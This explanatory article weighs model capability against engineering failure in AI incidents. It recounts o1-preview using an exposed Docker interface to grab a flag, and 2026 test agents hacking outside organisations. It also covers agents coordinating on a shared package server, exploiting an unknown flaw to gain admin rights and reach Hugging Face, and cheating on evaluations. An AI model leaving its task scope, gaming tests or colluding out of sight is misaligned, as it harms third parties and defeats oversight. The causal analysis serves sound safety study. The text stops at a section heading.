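# Attributing AI incidents to model capability or engineering failure

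## What is being disputed when an AI incident is explained

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's actions cause, or nearly cause, harm or unauthorised access. Developers, journalists and outside experts tend to explain such events in one of two ways. A model explanation attributes the event chiefly to what the AI model can do or tends to do, and an engineering explanation to how people built, configured or monitored the system around the model. The choice between them became a public dispute in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that models under test had acted against real outside systems. The models were working as agents, meaning that software called them in a loop and gave them tools so that they could take many actions towards a task.

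The disagreement is older than those events. A case from 2024 illustrates its parts well because it was small and nobody outside the company was harmed.

### A broken test in September 2024

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI (2024) published the system card, or safety report, for o1-preview and o1-mini, two models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The card includes results on capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which the player must break into a system and retrieve hidden data, the flag. The model was a weak hacker by 2026 standards. Given twelve attempts at each task, a near-final o1-preview solved 26.7% of the high-school challenges, none of the college ones and 2.5% of the professional ones.

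In one challenge, an earlier version of o1-preview had to exploit a flaw in software running in a separate container, a packaged program with its own files and network address. A bug in OpenAI's evaluation infrastructure kept that container from starting. When the model could not connect, it treated this as a possible fault in the network's name-lookup system and ran nmap, a standard tool for listing the machines and open services on a network. The scan did not find the target, but it found the control interface of Docker, the program that starts and stops containers, which a misconfiguration had left reachable on the host machine. The model used that interface to list the containers, identified the broken one and briefly tried to repair it. When that failed, it started a fresh copy of the challenge with a start-up command that printed the flag, and read the flag from the logs.

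An agent's sandbox is the isolated computing environment it is meant to stay in. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, instructions and memory. In these tests, it supplied the programs of Kali Linux, an operating system for security work, and allowed up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. Containment is broader and covers all the technical limits on what an agent can reach, such as network rules, permissions and isolation. In this case, one limit failed but others held. OpenAI wrote that its infrastructure "remained secure" despite the misconfiguration, and that its security did not rely on the boundary between the container and its host, or on the boundary of the virtual machine (a simulated computer) that served as the host.

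OpenAI gave both readings of the case in one sentence, calling the behaviour "benign and within the range of systems administration and troubleshooting tasks" and also saying that it reflected "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with quite different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and access. In this case, the means was control of the Docker host, which the model acquired once it could no longer reach its goal directly.

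Several accounts focused on the more dramatic half. Max Schwarzer, a researcher at OpenAI, posted that the model "broke out of its host VM", and Tom's Guide repeated the line for a general audience in *OpenAI's new ChatGPT o1 model 'cheated' on an impossible test*. ZME Science called the model's use of the Docker interface "unprecedented". *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled* (2025), a paper on what AI training can learn from computer security, called the case "a clear instance of reward hacking in the real world". Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. The paper said the model had "essentially escaped its testing environment", but added that the test network was isolated. Schwarzer's wording goes further than the facts in the card. The model got from a container to a service on the host virtual machine, and OpenAI described no step in which it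 left that machine.

The configuration reading explains the incident without this vocabulary. It begins with two faults by OpenAI. A container did not start, and a control interface was open when it should not have been. If the container had started, the model would have had an ordinary challenge to work on, and if someone had closed the interface, the scan would have found nothing to use. The model also did not have to defeat any protection to use Docker, since it sent ordinary commands to a service that accepted them. OpenAI scored the model's cybersecurity risk as Low.

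Still, the two faults alone do not explain how the model retrieved the flag. OpenAI reported that the o1 models were better than the older GPT-4o at breaking tasks into parts and revising failed plans, and that their reasoning skills contributed to more frequent reward hacking, including on tasks that bugs should have made impossible. A less persistent model would presumably have stopped at the connection error, but OpenAI's account of the case includes no run of GPT-4o in the same broken set-up to test this.

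In the card for the finished o1, dated 5 December 2024, OpenAI (2024) reported that it had not observed the reward hacking on cybersecurity tasks that it had seen with o1-preview. Someone who favours the model explanation could credit further training, while someone who favours the engineering explanation could suppose that staff had repaired the test. Both the model and OpenAI's evaluation method changed between the two cards, so nobody can attribute the improvement to one of them alone.

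### Capability, propensity and containment

In the phrase "model or engineering", the word "model" covers both capability and propensity. Capability is what a model can do when it tries, and propensity is what it tends to do in a given situation, regardless of its ability. A model may have the skill to break out of a sandbox and never use it, or may try repeatedly and lack the skill. Even a model with both the skill and the tendency needs an opening, which containment is meant to prevent.

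Sorted this way, the o1 case looks less impressive. The model needed only modest capability to run a scan, recognise Docker and issue commands that any administrator knows, and the opening was wide. Its propensity stood out, because it kept going after its target had vanished and went through the host to get the flag. Stated carefully, the claim of a new behaviour in 2024 was mostly about propensity, but the phrase "broke out" makes it sound like a claim about capability.

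Evaluators also measure the two differently. They measure capability by how often a model succeeds under favourable conditions, as with the challenge scores above, and propensity by how often it does a certain thing when it could do otherwise. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it tested tried at least sometimes to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations by taking an out-of-scope or expressly prohibited action to reach the task's goal. The rate of such attempts, which measures propensity rather than hacking skill, was 12.6% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

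Propensity can differ considerably between models in the same environment. Anthropic built a simulated challenge that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and found that Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so roughly 30% of the time. Since the challenge was the same, the gap has to come from the models. It is uncertain how far either figure applies to real systems, as Anthropic cautioned, because the test was a simulation and the newer models said so before they acted.

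Capability, propensity and containment each depend on both the model and the engineering around it. Measured capability depends on the harness. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested o1-preview in 2024, the model did worse than publicly available models in a simple harness but about as well as the best of them in a harness adapted to it, as OpenAI recorded in the same card. Propensity depends on the situation, which engineers create. For example, a bug that makes a task impossible leaves the model no legitimate way to finish it. Whether containment is adequate depends on the model's capabilities, so a network rule that was adequate for one generation of models can be inadequate for the next even if nobody has changed it. In August 2026, OpenAI attributed incidents at two outside testers to test configurations and controls "combined with the advancing capabilities of the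 recent models".

### Why developers test with safeguards switched off

The cases that revived the argument came close together. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI said that between 8 and 13 July its agents had got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests with an outside firm, Irregular. It later added a fourth case, from January 2026. Between 25 and 28 July, agents running on Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's own tests acted against users of the code-hosting site GitHub, among others. On 4 August, OpenAI disclosed that its models had also broken into a real website during a test at Irregular, as reported in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

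In all of these tests, and in the 2024 one, the testers had deliberately left out some protection. Developers measure a model's hacking skill before release to decide what safeguards it needs. If the model refuses the task or a filter blocks its output, it scores low regardless of its skill, and the developer learns little about what an attacker could get from the model by getting around either one. OpenAI (2026) described the aim as an estimate of "maximal cyber capabilities".

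The testers did not all leave out the same safeguards, and the difference matters for explaining the incidents. Classifiers are separate filters that screen a model's use for signs of misuse, while refusals come from the model's own training. OpenAI ran its July tests without its production classifiers and with models whose refusals it had reduced. In the tests described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models lacked the usual classifiers and misuse monitoring but kept their safety training, so they were not the "helpful-only" versions that the company sometimes uses. AISI had the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. It also gave its agents open internet access because, according to its *Incident Report* (2026), a capable human attacker would have it.

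Removing a classifier takes away a barrier without changing the model, whereas removing safety training changes the model itself, above all its propensity. The o1 card has a small piece of evidence on this. The version that used the Docker interface was "pre-mitigation", meaning it had not received the launch candidates' additional safety training. It scored about the same as the final version on the capture-the-flag challenges, so the training seems to have made little difference to capability as OpenAI measured it. Those scores cannot show whether the final version would have taken the same route to the flag.

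Without the other layers, safety depends almost entirely on containment. Anthropic acknowledged that testing without the safeguards of its released models, which it does to see what the underlying model can do, is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Incidents in these tests are also limited evidence about ordinary use, because a capture-the-flag exercise instructs the model to attack something and the public products have filters that the tests lacked. Anthropic said that those filters would have blocked the behaviour in its three cases. That is a reason to expect fewer such events among customers, but it does not show how the model behaves when the filters are absent or fail.

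### Cause, blame and prevention

Much of the argument over the 2026 incidents conflates three separate questions: what caused the event, who is to blame, and what would prevent the next one. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the idea that OpenAI's agent had gone rogue. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," Woodward told Scientific American. His statement helps explain the cause because it traces the agent's goal to the task people set. It does not show that the agent's choice of means was unremarkable, or that better instructions would have been enough to stop it.

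What caused an incident is a question of fact, and it can have several true answers. In the o1 case, the failed container, the open interface and the model's persistence all contributed, and an account that leaves out any of them is incomplete.

Blame concerns who ought to have acted differently and who answers for the damage. The question hardly arose for o1, because OpenAI had trained the model, written the test and run the infrastructure, so either explanation led back to OpenAI. In 2026 these roles were often split. AISI was testing models that other organisations had trained, so a model explanation of its incident points towards Anthropic and OpenAI, while an engineering explanation points towards AISI. *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the security researcher Charlie Eriksen, who thought that the agents had done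 nothing "humans haven't done before" and found the lack of human oversight more worrying. Eriksen then asked "who is ultimately responsible?", which a technical finding about what the agents did is not enough to answer.

The most practical way to prevent a repeat of an incident need not address its most striking cause. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking that exploits a flawed scoring rule, where the remedy is to change what earns the reward, from reward hacking that exploits a loosely built environment, where the remedy is to fix bugs or enforce limits that had been left implicit. The paper calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy", since the scoring rule and the environment together define the task. The o1 case falls on that boundary. OpenAI could have counted only flags that the model obtained through the intended vulnerability, or it could have closed the Docker interface.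 Closing the interface would have blocked this route whatever the model's tendencies. A stricter scoring rule would have denied the model credit for the flag but left the interface open to the next agent that scanned the network.

Anthropic deliberately separated blame from prevention. Its July account followed the custom of the blameless postmortem, a written review of what went wrong that is meant to find fixes rather than culprits. The company said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", while holding that many factors had contributed. In its later assessment, Anthropic wrote that the incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and also that Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail. These statements are consistent because the first is a claim about cause and the second sets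 a goal for prevention. AISI set the matching goal for those who build the tests, writing that containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

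## Theories of cause, and why both explanations can be true

Several things together caused the o1 incident, but people who argue about such events tend to treat every point in favour of the engineering explanation as a point against the model explanation, as if there were a fixed amount of causation to divide between them. The main philosophical accounts of causation in particular cases allow both explanations to be true.

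### The but-for test

Under the but-for test, the simplest of these accounts, A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Courts use this test, and the philosopher David Lewis built a theory on the same idea in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes his theory in detail. On Lewis's account, one checks whether a leak in a sandbox caused a break-in by imagining a situation with the same past, as close as possible to the real one but without the leak. If no break-in happens there, the break-in depended on the leak. An event's causes are whatever it depends on in this way, directly or through a chain of intermediate events.

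An agent's behaviour varies from run to run, so often nobody can say that removing a given factor would certainly have prevented the harm. Lewis allowed for chance by requiring only that the effect would have been much less likely without the cause.

In this invented example, a laboratory can run a weak or a strong model in a sealed or a leaky sandbox. Each combination has the following chance of harming somebody outside during a week of testing.

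| | Sealed sandbox | Leaky sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 1% | 5% |
| Strong model | 2% | 60% |

Suppose the laboratory runs the strong model in the leaky sandbox, where the chance of harm is 60%, and harm follows. The chance would have been 5% with the weak model in the same sandbox, and 2% with the strong model in a sealed one. Either change would have made the harm very unlikely, so the model's strength and the leak were both causes. Proving that a sealed sandbox would have prevented the harm does not count against the claim that a weaker model would have too, because the two claims concern different cells of the table.

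The computer scientist Joseph Halpern uses a similar case without the probabilities in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). Lightning strikes a forest, an arsonist drops a match, and the forest burns only because both happened, so the lightning and the match are each a but-for cause of the fire.

### Parts of a sufficient set

People can say that a leak caused harm even though most leaks do no harm. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, explained what such a statement can mean, using a house fire that experts trace to a short circuit. The short circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together were enough to start the fire. It was not sufficient alone, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right spot. Neither the short circuit nor the whole set was necessary for a fire, because an overturned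 oil stove could also have started one. Mackie called this an inus condition, short for an "insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient".

In symbols, A is an inus condition of an outcome if the outcome happens exactly when (A and X) or Y is true, and neither A nor X is enough alone. X is the rest of the set that contains A, and Y covers every other set of conditions that would have been enough. The claim that A caused the outcome on a given occasion adds that A and X were present and Y was absent.

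For an AI incident, A could be the strength of the model. X would then include the leak, a task that involves attacking something, and having no one watching closely enough to step in. Y would include a human intruder who broke into the same system that week. The leak could equally be A, with the strong model as part of X, so the formula gives no basis for calling one the cause and the other a mere condition. The formula also shows how to rebut a causal claim. A sceptic about the model explanation could show that a person supplied the decisive step, or that the same harm would have followed with any model.

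### When the agent had a second way out

The but-for test fails when something else would have produced the same effect. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Under the test, Suzy's throw therefore doesn't count as a cause, even though it broke the bottle.

Sandboxes often have more than one weakness, as the repeated breakout at OpenAI in July 2026 illustrates. In a hypothetical case, a strong agent could escape through an open port or with a leaked password, and it uses the port because it finds the port first. Closing the port would not have prevented the escape, because the agent would have used the password, and revoking the password would not have prevented it either. By the but-for test, then, neither weakness caused the escape, but the model's strength did, because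 a weak model could not have used either route. The test is therefore less likely to count any single weakness as a cause when a sandbox has many of them.

Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual cause, meaning the cause of a particular event, that deals with such cases. The analyst lists the relevant variables and writes an equation for each that gives its value in terms of the others. In Halpern's 2015 version, a factor or group of factors is an actual cause if it meets three conditions:

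- The factor and the outcome both really occurred.
- Some change to the factor would have removed the outcome, if the analyst may hold other chosen variables at the values they really had.
- No smaller part of the group meets the first two conditions.

In the example, the agent did not use the leaked password. With that fact held fixed, the agent would have stayed inside if the port had been closed, so the open port was an actual cause. The leaked password was not an actual cause, because if it alone had been revoked, the agent could still have used the port. The model's strength is still a cause.

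The same correction can restore the model as a cause. If the laboratory would otherwise have used an equally strong model that would also have escaped, replacing the model would not have prevented the harm. Under the but-for test, only the sandbox would then count as a cause. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, the model that actually ran is still a cause. However, removing a cause in this sense may not prevent the event. The open port was a cause of the escape, but closing it alone would not have prevented the escape.

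Philosophers have not settled on this definition. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, counted dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account, and Halpern wrote that he knew of no convincing way to show that any definition is right. The disagreement matters little for the two-by-two example, because Halpern proved that every but-for cause is a cause under all three versions of the definition.

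The choice of variables matters more. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, accept that a verdict about cause holds only for a particular set of variables and equations, and that two closely related sets can give opposite verdicts. Two investigators may therefore both calculate correctly and still reach different explanations. One who lists firewall rules, permissions and alerts, and treats the agent as a given, can find only an engineering explanation, while one who compares training methods inside a fixed sandbox can find only a model explanation.

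### Why percentages of blame have no unique value

When two causes interact to produce a single event, the question of how much each contributed has no answer. Lewontin (2006) made this argument about genes and environment in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 paper, using the analogy of two men building a wall. If both men lay bricks, we can compare their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. But when one man only prepares mortar for his partner to build with, comparing the amounts of mortar and brick would not show how much of the wall each man built.

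In the two-by-two example, replacing the strong model would have removed 55 of the 60 percentage points of risk, or 92%. Sealing the sandbox would have removed 58 points, or 97%. The shares add up to 188% because most of the risk exists only when a strong model runs in a leaky sandbox, and both calculations count that part in full.

Starting from the safest cell and adding one factor at a time does not help, because each factor's apparent contribution depends on the order. The risk rises by 59 percentage points, from 1% to 60%. If the strong model comes first, it adds 1 point and the leak then adds 58. If the leak comes first, it adds 4 points and the strong model then adds 55.

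The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a coalition's gains among its members, averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders of adding the factors. Here it assigns 28 points to the model and 31 to the leak, or 47% and 53%. These figures mostly reflect the method's rule for dividing joint effects. Of the 59 points, the strong model alone accounts for 1, the leak alone for 4, and their combination for 54. The method splits those 54 points equally because it treats the two factors symmetrically, though no fact about the incident requires it.

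The result also depends on how finely one divides the causes. Suppose the o1 incident needed all three of the failed container, the open interface and the model's persistence. A Shapley split then gives the model a third. If the analyst lists the container and the interface as one item, "infrastructure", the model's share rises to a half. A Shapley split may still help parties divide a bill if they agree on the list of causes beforehand, but it cannot settle which explanation is correct.

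Percentages do make sense when causes add up, as with the two bricklayers. They can also describe a whole population of events. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, notes wide agreement that it makes no sense to give either genes or environment particular credit in a single case, although one of them may well account for more of the variation across a population. Someone with records of thousands of tests could likewise ask how much of the variation in harm is associated with differences between models.

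The answer would hold only for those tests, because the strength of a cause depends on how common its partner causes are (Rothman and Greenland, 2005, *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*). With the risks in the table, replacing the weak model with the strong one raises the average chance of harm by 3.7 percentage points if 5% of sandboxes leak. The same replacement raises it by 52.3 points if 95% leak.

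Lewontin also warned against using such figures to choose remedies. Even if genes account for all the present variation in a trait, a change in the environment can change the trait completely. Similarly, if every laboratory used the same leaky sandbox, any systematic difference in their incident rates would have to come from something else, perhaps their models. Sealing the sandboxes could still prevent nearly all the incidents.

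### Different questions, different true answers

People who name different causes may be answering different questions. "What caused this man's skin cancer?" can mean "Why did he develop it now and not earlier?", and the answer may be a dose of radiation. It can also mean "Why did he develop it when other men exposed to radiation did not?" Radiation cannot be the answer to that, since they were all exposed to it. Mackie, who took the example from the philosopher Michael Scriven, called the range of cases being compared the causal field, and noted that a cause in one field need not be a cause in another.

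The same happens with AI incidents. A journalist interested in what is new about AI naturally asks why this model broke out when last year's did not. The comparison is between two models in the same leaky sandbox (60% with 5% in the example), so the answer is what changed in the model. A security auditor asks why it happened at this laboratory and not at one that follows good practice. The comparison is then between two sandboxes with the same strong model (60% with 2%), so the answer is the leak.

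People less often ask why the harm happened in one run and not in others with the same model and sandbox. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in about one run in eight. The difference must come from something that varied between runs, such as a bug that made the task impossible, or from chance. The model's general ability and any permanent weakness in the sandbox were the same in every run, so they can't explain it.

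Jonathan Schaffer and some other philosophers treat causation itself as a comparison, so that a full causal claim has four parts: a cause, an alternative to that cause, an effect, and an alternative to that effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Suzy, who steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill from an allergy. Stealing the cake rather than leaving empty-handed made her ill, but stealing it rather than paying for it did not. Similarly, a laboratory's decision to test a strong model rather than an old one may have caused a break-in, while its decision to test that model rather than an equally strong rival did not.

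James Woodward argues in *What Explains Causal Selection?* that people's choice of a causal question reflects their interests, but that once they have specified the question, an answer can be objectively correct or incorrect. The two sides of an incident dispute can therefore both be right by answering different questions, though either can still be wrong about its own. For example, "the model got stronger" is a false answer to the question about models if last year's model would have broken out just as often.

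### How people pick "the" cause

Many philosophers hold that everything an event depends on is equally a cause of it. Bebb and Beebee's *Causal selection and egalitarianism* calls this view egalitarian. On this view, the flow of electricity to a laptop causes an email to be sent as much as clicking "send" does. In ordinary speech, people single out one or two causes and treat the rest as background.

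*Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) argues that people pick out as the cause whatever departs from a norm. In an experiment it discusses, a receptionist keeps pens that administrative assistants are allowed to take but professors are not. An assistant and a professor each take one, and later the receptionist has no pen to write down an important message. If either had left a pen, there would have been no problem. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' agreement that the professor caused the problem averaged 5.2, compared with 2.8 for the assistant.

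Participants might simply have been blaming the professor. Hitchcock and Knobe tested this by surveying 3,422 people, including 327 philosophers, about a case with nobody to blame. A machine short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch its battery at the same time, and only the black wire is supposed to touch it. Agreement that the red wire caused the short circuit averaged 4.9, compared with 2.7 for the black wire, and the philosophers showed the same pattern.

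These norms can be statistical (what usually happens), moral, or about how a thing should function. Hitchcock and Knobe think that picking out departures from them is useful, because correcting an abnormal factor is usually a better way to prevent a repeat than adding another to compensate. But people with different norms will pick different causes. Hitchcock and Knobe cite an experiment in which opponents and supporters of abortion rights made different causal judgments about the same acts.

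This explains much of the argument about AI incidents. Many security specialists start from the norm that a sandbox for untrusted software must contain it whatever it does. They therefore expect a program to try every way out, and see a gap in the sandbox as the departure from the norm. Charlie Eriksen's comparison of the agents with humans likewise treats the agents' conduct as normal. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the ends their developers intend, tend to start from the norm that a model should stay within the scope of its task even when it could leave. They see misconfigurations as routine, and a model that exploits one as the departure. The two groups can agree on every cell of the two-by-two table and still disagree about which factor was "the" cause.

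Beliefs about what is common can have the same effect. Woodward discusses a measure of causal strength that Thomas Icard and colleagues proposed in 2017. It combines how necessary and how sufficient a factor is, weighting these by how often the factor occurs. When an outcome needs two independent factors, C and A, the strength of C is 1 − P(C) + P(A)·P(C), where P is a factor's frequency. Suppose an expert thinks that 90% of tests now use a strong model and only 10% of sandboxes leak. The leak then scores 0.99 and the model 0.19. If the expert held the opposite beliefs, the scores would be reversed. The measure fits many experiments on how people select causes, though not all, according to Woodward. It suggests that people will increasingly cite the leak as strong models become common, even if the two factors still combine in the same way.

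Whether an omission counts as a cause depends even more heavily on norms. If a client's flowers die because nobody watered them, they would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen had done so, but most people say that only the gardener's omission killed them, because watering was the gardener's job. Engineering explanations often cite omissions, such as failures to close the interface, check the network rule or keep watch. Many people could have done these things, so naming one person's or company's omission as the cause assumes that the task was theirs. When a developer, an outside tester and a cloud provider share the work, the dispute may really be about whose task it was.

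### What accident research adds

Researchers who study accidents in industry, aviation and medicine have their own reasons for distrusting single-cause explanations. In *Human Error* (1990) and later work, the psychologist James Reason described safety as a series of defences, each with weaknesses. This became known as the Swiss cheese model, because an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. Reason separated active failures, such as an operator's mistake, from latent conditions, which may go unnoticed until something triggers them. The open Docker interface in the o1 case was a latent condition. In the 2026 tests, the testers had also removed some defences on purpose, so fewer weaknesses had to line up.

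The picture of a hazard passing through the holes by luck needs adjusting for agents, because an agent can keep trying. If three layers each fail one time in ten, independently of one another, a random hazard gets through all three one time in a thousand. An agent that makes a thousand independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, and a capable agent improves on that by learning from its failures.

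The sociologist Charles Perrow put more weight on the system as a whole. *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argues that some systems are so complex that small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and so tightly coupled that the effects spread before anyone can intervene. Perrow called accidents in these systems "normal" because the design makes them unavoidable in the long run, however careful the staff. The o1 case partly fits, since a failed container and an open interface, each minor alone, combined into a route that nobody had planned. The theory fits less well when a tester leaves an internet connection open, because that is a single failure with foreseeable results. Calling it a normal accident would excuse a mistake that an ordinary check could have caught.

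*Engineering a Safer World* (2011), by the engineer Nancy Leveson, treats accidents as failures of control. It starts from the constraints that a system must respect to be safe and examines how people and machines were supposed to enforce them. Accidents often happen because whoever is in control has a false picture of the system. Anthropic's tests fit this description, since the company intended the environments to have no internet connection but they had one. The constraint in such a test might be that the agent acts only on the machines set up for it. Network rules enforce this from outside the model, and the model's training is also meant to enforce it.

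On Leveson's view, a model that leaves its permitted scope is itself evidence of an engineering failure, because developers engineer models too. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats a model's behaviour as outside human control. Taken too far, however, it makes every incident an engineering failure by definition and hides a practical difference between repairs. Changing a model's training and closing a network port take different skills and amounts of time, and are often done by different people.

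Leveson also objects to the search for a "root cause". Any chain of events can be traced back indefinitely, so investigators have to choose where to stop, and they often stop at something familiar, something they know how to fix or somebody they can blame. The o1 case has at least two chains. Asking why the Docker interface was reachable leads to a misconfiguration, then to whoever set up the host and whatever checks were missing. Asking why the model used the interface leads to its persistence, then to the training that rewarded finishing tasks. Investigators would therefore find a different "root cause" depending on which question they asked first. Tracing causes backwards is still a good way to find things to repair, but it is a mistake to expect a single root cause.

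### When "both" is an evasion

Attributing an incident to both the agent and its surroundings is informative only with an estimate of what would have happened if one of them had been different. Every action by an agent depends on both, so without such an estimate the same answer fits every incident. That answer can also suit everyone involved, because it leaves no one in particular responsible for a fix. Four invented cases show that the estimates can differ widely even when the outcome is the same.

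| | Weak model, sealed | Weak model, leaky | Strong model, sealed | Strong model, leaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong interaction | 1% | 5% | 2% | 60% |
| Sandbox does nearly all the work | 1% | 55% | 2% | 60% |
| Model does nearly all the work | 1% | 5% | 57% | 60% |
| Effects simply add up | 1% | 30% | 31% | 60% |

In all four cases, a strong model in a leaky sandbox causes harm 60% of the time, so the incident alone is not enough to tell which case applies. If the risk comes almost entirely from the sandbox, the weak model would have caused harm almost as often, and presenting the event as a sign of new capability would be misleading. If the risk comes almost entirely from the model, the strong model would escape the sealed sandbox too, and the leak was only the easiest way out. "Both" is the right answer in the other two cases. When the two factors interact strongly, either using the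 weak model or sealing the sandbox would have removed nearly all the risk. When their effects add up, each change would have removed only about half of it, and dividing responsibility by percentage is legitimate.

Investigators can distinguish these cases with two tests. They can run an older or weaker model in the faulty environment, and if it breaks out about as often as the strong model, the strong model's added capability was not decisive. They can also run the strong model after repairing the sandbox, and if it still breaks out, the known fault was not decisive. Both tests need many repetitions, because a single run without a breakout is weak evidence when the chance of harm is well below 100%.

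The comparisons work only if the investigator defines "leaky" and "strong" without looking at the result. If a sandbox counts as leaky whenever an agent gets out of it, the engineering explanation can never be false. The same is true of the model explanation if a model counts as strong because it got out. A better definition of a leak is a weakness that a competent reviewer would have found beforehand with the methods of the time. A previously unknown flaw that the agent discovered would then not count as a leak, and the escape would belong in the "strong model, sealed" column.

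The word "strong" also does not distinguish capability from propensity. If two models differ in both, comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. Showing that requires comparing models that have similar skill but differ in how readily they leave the permitted scope, or the reverse.

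## OpenAI's report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, after agents had taken over a server in one of its test environments, OpenAI fixed the flaw they had used and ran strong models there again. It did not intend this as an experiment. Within a day, agents had reached the internet by another route, and a few days later they broke into Hugging Face.

The fullest account is the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026, along with a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside check on part of the story, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, based mainly on agents' transcripts from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

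### A server with access to the internet

The July tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a flag. The agents ran in containers with no direct internet access. They still needed to install software packages, so OpenAI gave them access to its own copy of Artifactory, a JFrog package server that downloaded packages from the internet and passed them on. By design, many agents shared the same login to the server.

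This arrangement had two weaknesses. The server could reach the internet, so an agent that could make the server fetch any address had internet access too. Agents that OpenAI wanted to keep separate also shared the server, so they could read what others wrote there. Both weaknesses came from design choices made for ordinary reasons. OpenAI wrote that its controls "balanced security and utility" given its understanding of the threat at the time.

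### Impossible tasks and notes between agents in May

The trouble began in training, two months before the attack. On 8 May OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on Google Drive files the agent could not reach. The agent worked on the task for a long time and tried to get the files through the package server. It failed, but it left a file on the server. On 12 May another agent, whose task lacked a protein database file, reasoned that some other agent might have it and left a note asking for it. By the next day other agents had found such notes, and agents began using the server as an improvised message board.

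The agents posted to the board with the login OpenAI had given them, so this required no hacking. Their persistence and the idea that other agents might be within reach came from the model, while the broken tasks, the shared login and a common place to write were part of their environment. OpenAI believes the idea came from training in which agents worked together through an official tool.

The next step took more skill. By 26 May, agents had exploited a vulnerability in the server to reach the internet through it, partly by using information from the board. At about the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and gaining internet access it was not supposed to have. OpenAI did not describe any action that followed.

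In May, an agent in a training experiment where agents had a permitted route to the internet used a Hugging Face user's publicly exposed access token to look for its missing file. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated research workload found six such tokens and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face and run a relay there for their own web traffic. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this with the July break-in.

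OpenAI began training the model that later led the attack, a "highly persistent" experimental model, on 11 June, while the board was active. Its agents could read what earlier models had posted. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the dates from OpenAI's 5 August talk at Black Hat, a security conference. OpenAI said that the model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the attack, and that its training aimed at persistence and collaboration between agents, among other things. Its training therefore probably set it apart more than its size did.

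### The alert of 27 June

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run found a flaw in the package server that JFrog did not know about, and used it to gain administrator rights from the common login. They then created administrator accounts and installed add-ons that let them run commands on the server. This step required considerable capability from the model, since finding an unknown flaw in widely used commercial software takes skill. It also depended on the common login the agents started with.

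A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, a Saturday, because something was scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

OpenAI has not explained that advice. One plausible reason is that agents in a hacking test are supposed to scan and attack things, so an alarm that would be serious elsewhere looks routine. But the responders had also learned that agents in separate runs were communicating and moving through OpenAI's network, neither of which was part of the test.

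Stopping the run might not have prevented the July attack, since the board and the route to the internet were both older than the run, and training runs used the same kind of server. But a fuller investigation would probably have found the agents' administrator accounts, which were a day old. The alert did not lead responders to the takeover. They found it on 5 July because the volume of agent activity had crashed the server late the night before.

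The staff then acted quickly, taking the server offline on 5 July and revoking the agents' credentials. By the end of 6 July they had removed the common login from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable path, restricted the kinds of request agents could make, and switched to a rebuilt server. They also reported the flaw to JFrog.

According to OpenAI, the leaders of this response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Yet responders had identified the board on 27 June, and another team had seen it in May. This fits Nancy Leveson's account of accidents, because the people in control had a false picture of the system. They thought intruders had exploited a bug in a server, so they fixed the bug and rebuilt the server, which would have been sensible if that had been the whole problem.

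### The restart and the second way out

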